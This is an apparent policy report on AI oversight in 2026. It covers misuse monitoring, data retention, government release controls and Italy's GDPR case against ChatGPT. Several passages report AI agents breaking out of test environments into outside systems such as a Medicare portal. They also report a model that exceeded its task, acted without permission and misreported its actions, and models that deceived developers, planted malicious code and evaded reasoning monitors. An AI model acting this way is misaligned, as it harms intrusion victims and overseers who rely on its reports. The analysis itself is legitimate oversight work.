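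Anthropic also published no evidence for attributing the operation to the Chinese state. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of cyberattacks, describes the group more cautiously as having a "likely" connection to China. The estimate of 80% to 90% is hard to check too. Anthropic based it on the speed, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second at the peak. No person could work that fast, but ordinary scripts can, so speed alone doesn't show how many of the decisions Claude made.

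None of this casts much doubt on the central claim that a group used Claude to break into several organisations. Anthropic had little reason to invent it. The company could gain from appearing vigilant, and it used the report to argue that defenders need Claude too, but it was also admitting that its safeguards had failed against a serious attacker.

Anthropic now handles such cases regularly. It published another misuse report in September 2026, and the malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 of Anthropic's labels for attacker groups to that report.

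### The 30-day retention rule for Fable 5

Anthropic must have kept records of the group's conversations, because it reconstructed a campaign that ran over many days. But some business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the company did not keep their prompts and answers. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it stopped honouring those contracts for the new models and said it would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, including those sent through other companies' cloud services. Forrester told businesses in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they could not opt out.

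JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes Anthropic's reason, which was that the models need safeguards that "operate over a retained window of usage data". A company that deletes each exchange immediately can still block a plainly dangerous request, but it can't compare requests across days or accounts.

The rule probably adds less than one would expect from this argument. Consumer accounts already had a retention period, and Anthropic said the change applied only to organisations with zero data retention. Many of these are banks, hospitals and law firms, which seem unlikely to run hacking campaigns. Retention matters more if someone steals a bank's login, since zero retention would hide the thief's activity along with the bank's.

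Retaining this data considerably reduced users' privacy. A programmer using an AI agent may send it most of a company's source code in a month, and a lawyer may send documents that only a few people are allowed to read. Anthropic promised not to train models on the retained data or use it for anything unrelated to safety, and to log every time an employee looked at it. It also said it would delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". In the Hacker News discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, which lebovic started, one user complained that this wording let the company keep data for as long as it liked. An exception for active investigations would be reasonable, but "almost all" doesn't limit how long an exception can last.

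Anthropic also lost business over its data retention requirement. Companies that held other people's confidential data would have had to change contracts and tell their customers that a new vendor was storing it. Some are bound by rules on who may read legal or medical material, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that the company backed away from the requirement in September after businesses objected.

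Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, came out of talks with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider systemically important worldwide. These customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of activity, but they send warnings to the customer, whose staff can investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, though customers pay their cloud provider for storage.

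This should work well against stolen logins, because a bank wants to know if a thief is using its account. But if the customer were the attacker, the warning would go to the people responsible. Anthropic can reduce that risk by choosing carefully who is eligible. Anthropic may also find it harder to connect misuse across several companies when each holds its own records, and the announcement doesn't explain how it would do so.

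Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero retention. Anthropic said in June that retention was necessary for these models, but it apparently now considers a few months without it tolerable for customers it trusts. An Anthropic support page that also covers Fable 5.2, released in November, still describes a phased introduction.

OpenAI is trying to solve the same problem differently. In August it announced Private Safety Processing, which Willing described as a way to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

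### OpenAI's system for monitoring and halting models

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is the company's fullest account of its own practice. It describes the usual layers of training, blocking and monitoring, plus the isolation of models from outside systems. Much of the post is about OpenAI's own agents, which had repeatedly escaped test environments that year. In the worst incident, in July, agents in a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

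OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models inside and outside the company, including every internal use in which a model has tools. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work. Staff can also stop a job through the Control Room system. 凤凰网's *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) adds that the servers running the models enforce the stop, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

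The reported 35-second limit is accurate but narrow. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published on 9 November, counts from "a decision to intervene", not from when the model starts misbehaving. The promise also covers only research jobs, so it doesn't indicate how quickly OpenAI could stop a criminal using ChatGPT or withdraw a commercial model.

An agent working at two operations a second, slower than the 2025 espionage campaign at its peak, could still carry out 70 more in 35 seconds. But the delay before anyone decides to intervene is likely to matter far more. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reported, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI took a week to notice the Hugging Face attack, by which time others had contained it and alerted the FBI.

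Detection worked better on 20 September, when monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it fixed the gap. However, TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed. Control Room is designed to avoid a similar failure by stopping research models' output if the system itself goes down. OpenAI has not claimed that its isolated environments are impossible to escape, and it has its own models try to break out of them to find weaknesses.

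OpenAI has also set up a procedure for telling the public about unexpected or worrying model behaviour. In September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of such behaviour from the previous six months. Employees can flag an incident for possible disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group.

That gives employees a way to object, but OpenAI still decides what to publish. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) makes the broader criticism that AI labs alone control what the public learns about their safety incidents. Some laws now require labs to report serious incidents, but the public accounts may be far from complete. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged at least 80 incidents in which agents had escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. That count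 and OpenAI's may use different definitions, so OpenAI has not necessarily concealed the rest.

### The Medicare portal and the delay in telling Australia

An incident in Australia shows how long notification can take. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent had not been jailbroken, since nobody had prompted it to get past its safeguards, and it lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on public models. But the company still had to detect the intrusion, investigate it and tell the victim, as it would after a jailbreak.

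*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) sets out in order the emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament in November, which form an unusually exact record.

| Date, Australian time | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after reviewing billions of past agent runs | 54 |
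| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a security flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI failed to detect the break-in for the first 54 days. It apparently had no monitor that recognised the break-in as it happened, and found it only by searching old records. That is a good reason to keep such records, at least for a company's own agents, because OpenAI could not have found the breach in August if it had deleted the records in June.

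The next 29 days of delay are harder to excuse. By 12 August, OpenAI knew about a flaw in a government website that others might also have discovered, and the agency couldn't fix it without being told. OpenAI could have sent a short warning and followed up later, even if it wanted to confirm the details first.

It then sent the message, which described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, to an address meant for tips from the public. Services Australia's staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords, though the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and created a small test file on the server.

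The Australian government added its own delay. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. By then, some officials were worried that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure. In *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, Hollingworth (2026) reported that the breach might also have affected three other government systems.

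Services Australia has itself been slow to report breaches. An official audit, covered in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, examined 165 data breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator over seven years. The agency took at least 50 days to report 117 of them (71%) after learning of the breach. By the same measure, OpenAI took about 29 days, or somewhat longer if it knew before 12 August. The comparison is imperfect because the agency was telling a regulator about data that had already leaked, while OpenAI had the more urgent task of telling a victim about a flaw that was still open.

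OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, which should make a repeat less likely during research. But after a model passes its safety review, employees can use it with access to the internet and company systems. For those uses, OpenAI still relies on monitors to notice a break-in quickly.

### What monitoring misses

A company can monitor only its own products. When Anthropic investigated the espionage campaign, it acknowledged that it could observe only Claude, though it thought attackers were probably using other companies' models in similar ways. An attacker could use one company's model to study a target and another's to write the exploit, leaving neither company with enough evidence to act. Sharing information about suspicious accounts would help, but it would spread private data further.

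Monitoring is also weaker against patient attackers. The espionage group worked faster than any person could, and it kept going until its activity triggered an alarm. A group that sent a few requests a day from an account resembling a small security firm's would be much harder to distinguish from a real customer. With a 30-day window, monitoring would also miss the connection between steps taken two months apart, unless it had already flagged the earlier one.

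Review afterwards can also come too late. If a jailbreak gives someone the one missing step for making a biological weapon, they will still have it after the company bans their account the next day. Investigators could alert the police, who might find the person in time, but for such requests a company has to rely mainly on its classifiers.

The largest gap is open-weight models running on people's own machines, because the developer will usually learn of an attack only if the victim or the police trace it to the model. Some people run open-weight models through hosting companies, which could do some monitoring. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require those companies, as well as developers and users, to secure the systems they control. A criminal group with its own servers could ignore such a rule. An attacker whom Anthropic bans can switch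 to an open-weight model run on their own machine, which may be less capable but has no provider monitoring its use. The organisations under attack then have to detect the intrusion themselves.

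## Two OpenAI releases held back: GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Astra

Monitoring only helps once people are using a model. A company can also hold a model back before then, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. In June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the US government asked it to. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly in OpenAI's own tests.

### The executive order of 2 June

The request followed Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, ten days before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The order instructs federal agencies, so it does not directly require anything of AI companies. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, it gave the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to design a framework for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Latham & Watkins'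 *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gave the deadline as 1 August.

Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes what developers would be able to do under the framework:

1. They can ask the government whether a model counts as covered. Officials set the threshold using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities.
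2. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets it.
3. They can work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

The 30-day limit applies only to the government's early access, which ends when the first trusted partners receive the model. The public might wait much longer.

The NSA runs the benchmark, according to Ropes & Gray (2026). There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret. A developer that had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers might learn from them what officials fear most. But because of this secrecy, a company may be unable to tell why officials consider its model dangerous, and nobody outside the government can check whether they treat similar models alike.

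Trump had nearly signed a stricter version in May. Tech Policy Press reported that this draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and that some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked the text. PBS quoted him telling reporters that he didn't want to do anything to get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed the June version without a ceremony.

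Both versions disclaim any power to license models. The final one rules out a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes further wording that applies this to both developing and releasing models. The White House also said on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

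However, the disclaimer Taft quotes begins "Nothing in this section", so it only stops officials from claiming licensing power under the order itself. They keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls Lutnick used ten days later. Lawyers noticed early that the voluntary scheme might not stay voluntary. Ropes & Gray called it "voluntary in form", and Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), thought it could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

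### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The framework did not yet exist when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. By the next day, Altman had told staff in a memo that OpenAI would begin with a limited release. He wrote that the company had made clear to the government that limited release was "not our preferred long term model".

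The national security concerns about GPT-5.6 came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). Officials reportedly believed that a staggered release would let American intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals or hostile governments could use the model. TechSpot said it was unclear how officials would choose which customers got access.

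On Friday 26 June, OpenAI announced the preview of three models in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026): Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reported that around 20 organisations had access and that the government had approved them. OpenAI used milder language, calling them trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that it told the government who they were. The press accounts, which say that officials approved customers case by case, describe much more government control, and OpenAI had a reason to play that down while it was objecting to the process.

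OpenAI wrote that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks, which suggests it expected that refusing would delay the model longer. Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline at the time.

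### How dangerous GPT-5.6 was

Officials had some reason to worry. One official had dismissed the threat from other companies' models because none exceeded Mythos. But OpenAI now reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, while producing about a third as much text.

OpenAI's own rules, though, allowed it to release the model. Sol found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not combine them into a complete working exploit by itself under the conditions OpenAI tested. OpenAI therefore rated it below Critical for cybersecurity. In the system card for the later wide launch, OpenAI rated all three models High for both cyber and biological risk, which meant it could release them with strong safeguards.

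Under those safeguards, when a classifier detects a possible violation in a high-risk case, the system can pause the answer while a larger model reads the conversation, then withhold the answer if it breaks the rules. OpenAI also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. For jailbreaks found later, it has a rapid process in which staff reproduce the jailbreak, decide how urgent it is, fix it and add it to their regular tests, but OpenAI gave no deadlines for these steps.

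The same announcement suggests that the government was not the only reason for the slow release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI wrote that its tests could not capture every way people might misuse the model, and that this uncertainty was one reason for a phased release. It also used the preview to measure how often its safeguards blocked legitimate work. OpenAI might therefore have started with a small group anyway, though probably one larger than 20 and chosen without officials' involvement.

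News of the government's approval for a wider release came on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, and OpenAI then made the three models generally available. The delay had little effect on most customers, who could keep using GPT-5.5.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The White House finished the framework in August and, as the *AISN* newsletter reported, decided not to publish it. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

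The public therefore knows the framework mainly through the June order, which sets out who designed it, the classified benchmark, and the 30 days of early access. The public does not know how capable a model must be to be covered, how long the stage limited to trusted partners may last, or what happens if a company disputes the result or declines to take part. Any of these could matter more to a developer than the 30-day limit. For example, a company could give officials a model for 30 days, then spend six months limited to 20 customers, and the whole process would comply with the framework.

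Classifying the benchmark doesn't explain this secrecy, because officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish the procedure, including the rules for passing and for appealing a failure. The rest of the document may contain sensitive information, but the White House has not publicly made that case in any detail.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, despite the disclaimer. Under such a system, a company needs permission before it acts and can expect a penalty if it acts without permission. The claim is therefore about how officials have behaved since June, and the evidence is stronger for some parts of it than for others.

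The evidence is strongest that officials have decided which customers could use a model, as they did with GPT-5.6 and with the approved list for Mythos 5. There is also good evidence that companies waited for permission. OpenAI held back its wide release until the government approved it, and Lutnick said at the end of June that the department had worked with Anthropic to "approve" Fable 5.

The penalty is harder to establish. Lutnick's order showed that the government could take a model off the market within hours, and Kessler's remark to Congress about the "tools" BIS has for uncooperative companies was close to a threat. But Lutnick acted against Anthropic after a report of a jailbreak, not because the company had refused a review before launch. Anthropic maintains that officials had explicitly approved the launch of Fable 5. If so, approval protected the model for only three days. Companies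 would then have the burdens of a licence without its main benefit, which is knowing what they are allowed to do.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off Fable 5, so fear of a similar order can't explain all of its cooperation. But before 12 June, OpenAI seems only to have shown officials the model, which is a much smaller concession than letting them decide who may buy it. By the time Altman spoke to Lutnick about GPT-5.6, Lutnick had already cut off OpenAI's main competitor. No company has publicly refused a request of this kind, so nobody knows how free companies are to refuse.

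Another reply accepts that officials are controlling releases but argues that they should, because attackers can start using a new model the day it comes out, while Congress might take years to pass a law. On this view, giving defenders a short head start does little harm if the danger is real. This is a good argument for what officials did in June, when the framework was not due until August and a model roughly as capable as Mythos Preview would otherwise have gone on general sale with no time for defenders to prepare. It is a weaker argument for keeping the rules secret in November, because officials had already written them by then.

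"Licensing" therefore seems a fair description of how the government treated the two most capable American labs in June and July. It is less clear whether the word fits what has happened since August, because outsiders can't tell whether officials are using the secret framework as a light, voluntary check or as a firm condition of release.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

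The Accord concerns how a company runs itself, whereas the June framework concerns whether a particular model may go on sale. Outside auditors could be quite useful because the public currently relies on each lab's own account of its tests, but their value depends on what they may examine and whether they can publish their findings. Companies have to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may begin without an agreed standard to apply. The commitments are also voluntary and, as with GPT-5.6, it is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

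### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The day before the signing, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that The Wall Street Journal had broken the news earlier that Monday.

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only that month. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But it did poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend, including when nobody is trying to misuse it. *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026) summarises the failures described by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as failures of scope, authorisation and honest reporting.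 The model went beyond its assigned tasks, acted without the user's permission, and did not accurately report what it had done.

These failures are worse together. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and it deletes a colleague's files because that is the quickest way to finish. If the agent reports the deletion, somebody can restore the files from a backup, but if it reports that it only rearranged them, nobody may notice until the backup has expired. The same behavior would be far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's servers, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into outside systems that summer.

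As with the Medicare breach, a case like this involves no jailbreak, so a classifier that screens requests would have nothing to block. Developers have to rely on training, limits on what the agent can access, and monitoring of its actions.

OpenAI made the decision itself, and Jain explained it publicly. The thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework concern dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on behaviour. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described a separate alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. It is not clear whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed that check or a later one, or what score it needed.

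The decision hurt OpenAI, which announced it on the eve of DevDay, its event for developers. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, considered the suspicion that OpenAI was trying to make its technology sound impressively dangerous. He found it unconvincing, partly because investors had been responding badly to talk of unsafe models.

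Jackson praised the decision but thought it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one making it. A lab makes money by having the best model on sale, and even if OpenAI resists the temptation to release one too soon, a competitor that is behind may not. His evidence included a report on GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, which the UK's AI Security Institute published that same Monday. In simulations, the model had created fake identities to deceive software developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It attacked more often than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

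That report makes OpenAI's standard harder to understand. GPT-6.1 Astra must have done worse than GPT-6 Astra on some tests, but the older model's behaviour was also worrying. OpenAI may have judged the two by different standards, perhaps because it is much easier to hold back a model that nobody uses yet than to withdraw one and interrupt customers' work.

### How GPT-6.2 Astra came to be released

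OpenAI planned to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions of GPT-6 while it tried to correct the behaviour. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported safety results for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, including results on whether the model respects warnings and avoids deceiving users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers got access the same day, alongside the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI rated both models Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was also the first model it had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. GPT-5.6 had not reached either level.

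The improvement in behaviour was less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, went through OpenAI's safety findings:

- Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.
- Both had become easier to jailbreak in some respects, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse in high-risk areas.
- Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test.
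- In some tests, Astra was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But leaving obstacles out of a report resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may be much milder in the new model, but outsiders can't check without comparable figures for GPT-6.1 Astra. Test awareness also makes the other results less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with a customer.

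The results suggest that, in practice, OpenAI required a new model to perform about as well as the one already on sale. Mowshowitz objected that this standard is too low, because he considered GPT-6 Astra badly misaligned to begin with. He also argued that similar scores mean developers are falling behind, since models are becoming more capable and better at recognizing tests. A fixed minimum would avoid that problem, but a company would first have to decide how much deception it could accept in a product.

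### Comparing the two decisions

| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | Officials asked, and OpenAI agreed | OpenAI |
| Main concern | What attackers could do with it | What it might do without permission |
| Criteria | No published rule for choosing customers or ending the preview | Three general failings, with no known pass mark |
| Test results | OpenAI published a system card with the preview | OpenAI does not appear to have published any |
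| Outcome | Wider release after approval on 8 July | Never released; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |

The government and OpenAI looked for different dangers, and either could have missed the problem that worried the other. GPT-5.6 was acceptable under OpenAI's own rules when officials asked for a limited release. The classified benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so officials might have flagged GPT-6.1 Astra for its hacking ability without learning that it misreported its own actions. If governments assessed models before release, as Jackson proposes, they would need to test behaviour as well as capability.

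OpenAI was more open than the government in both cases, but it did not disclose enough for anyone to check its judgement. It announced the GPT-5.6 request and its objection on the day the preview began, while officials have never published their full reasons. With GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI explained itself only after the Journal's report, and only in general terms. It could have released the scores without endangering anyone, because attackers cannot exploit a model that nobody can use.

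Accountability was weak in both cases too. A customer who lost business because of the GPT-5.6 preview would probably have struggled to sue, because the request wasn't binding and OpenAI could have said it agreed voluntarily. Legion LegalTech at least had a formal order to challenge. Nobody outside OpenAI could have forced it to follow its own policy and shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, or stopped it from reversing that decision a week later.

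Officials and labs are also likely to make opposite mistakes. Officials may be too cautious, because they would take much of the blame if a newly released model helped someone attack a power grid but lose little when a useful product arrives a month late. A lab may be too eager to release, because a delay hurts the lab itself, while much of the harm from an attack falls on other people. OpenAI resisted that pressure in September, but one example of good judgement is not a reason to depend on it.

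OpenAI proposed a partial remedy on the day it confirmed that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally this documentation would become a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and admits that AI systems are harder to analyse. The proposal covers only training. A similar document for each release would give an outside auditor something specific to check, including the score a model had to reach and the score it got.

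## Suspensions ordered outside the United States: ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok

Three years before Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after the country's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered it to stop handling the personal data of people there. Regulators in Italy and South Korea acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, in early 2025. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, over sexualised images of real people.

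The Italian and Korean regulators objected to what the companies did with people's data, and Grok's users could get the images by asking for them, so none of these suspensions was a response to a jailbreak. But the governments still had to make an AI service unavailable and then decide when the company had done enough to bring it back, as US officials did in June 2026.

### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that the bug might also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' credit cards. The Garante opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, according to its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

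The investigation soon went well beyond the leak. On 30 March the Garante's president issued an emergency order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which allows a national authority to limit a company's use of personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, list four findings behind it:

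- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting and using their data.
- It had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data.
- ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from using ChatGPT, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

The order required OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot there without processing such data, so it blocked users in the country. Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023).

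On 3 April, OpenAI offered to meet, and two days later its managers spoke to the Garante's board by video. The company also asked the regulator to lift the order. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, and the regulator would suspend the order as soon as OpenAI met the first seven.

| What the Garante required | Deadline in 2023 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
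| 1. Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data | 30 April | Published one in its privacy policy and help centre |
| 2. Let people in Italy object to training on data about them from other sources, even if they don't use ChatGPT | 30 April | Set up an online form and an email address |
| 3. Let people correct false information about them, or erase it if correction is technically impossible | 30 April | Accepted requests, but said it was still researching how to make corrections |
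| 4. Show users the privacy notice before they register | 30 April | Added links to the home, login and registration pages |
| 5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April | Cited its "legitimate interest" instead |
| 6. Let users opt out of that training | 30 April | Provided a form |
| 7. Ask users their age and turn away those too young | 30 April | Asked new users for a date of birth and existing users for a declaration |
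| 8. Plan a real age check | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Suggested several methods, then chose an outside company, Yoti |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed an interview and newspaper notices without agreeing them first |

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven conditions and reopened ChatGPT in Italy the same day, 29 days after the order. A spokesman said the company had "met or clarified" the regulator's concerns, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023).

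"Clarified" seems the better word for some of them. Nobody had found a reliable way to stop ChatGPT from making false statements about people, and the third condition allowed for this by accepting erasure as an alternative. An 11-year-old could also get around the age question by entering an earlier year of birth. But the Garante had asked only for a check on the age users declared, and had put off the harder problem of verifying their actual age until September.

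OpenAI had more trouble meeting the conditions that came due after ChatGPT's return. For the media campaign, it placed notices in the newspapers *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*, and counted an interview in *La Repubblica* with its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, as part of it. Three days later, the Garante objected that it had never approved any of this. OpenAI offered to add television and radio messages, but in June the Garante judged the plan below expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the regulator's logo.

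On 29 September, one day before the deadline, OpenAI told the Garante it would use Yoti to check ages. Users could show an identity document or take a selfie from which Yoti's software would estimate their age, with a stated error of 1.79 years. The Garante had reserved the right to intervene again if OpenAI fell short, but it had much less leverage once Italians could use ChatGPT again. It might have had more if it had required the campaign and the age check before ChatGPT could return, though users would then have waited months.

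### The fine and the Court of Rome

The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. It found that the company had failed to report the March 2023 leak to the Garante, had started training without identifying a legal basis, had told people too little about how it used their data, and had lacked a proper age check. It also penalised OpenAI for not carrying out the media campaign the Garante had required in April 2023, and ordered a new six-month campaign. OpenAI's April 2023 changes did not prevent the fine, which covered its conduct before those changes and its poor compliance with the Garante's conditions afterwards.

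OpenAI went to court, and in March 2025 a judge suspended the fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's civil court, annulled the fine and the rest of the decision.

The court based its decision on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across the EU answers mainly to the regulator of the country where it has its main base. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, and the Irish regulator formally recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its fine almost nine months later.

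The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before February 2024, and it had sent Ireland only the files on continuing ones. The judge, Damiana Colla, disagreed, relying on an opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. She reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on whether a violation was complete, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew which regulator should have handled the case. Other national regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

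The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not decide whether the company had broken the law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore overstates the ruling when it describes it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will now take up the allegations. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and says in a notice there that the removal is temporary.

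The judgment concerned the fine, not the suspension of 2023. The court also noted that the GDPR lets any national regulator take provisional measures when people's rights urgently need protection. Another European country could probably still suspend a chatbot at short notice, even if only Ireland could impose a lasting penalty. In this case the emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, while the slower, more thorough proceedings have so far produced no penalty.

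### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek how they used people's data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

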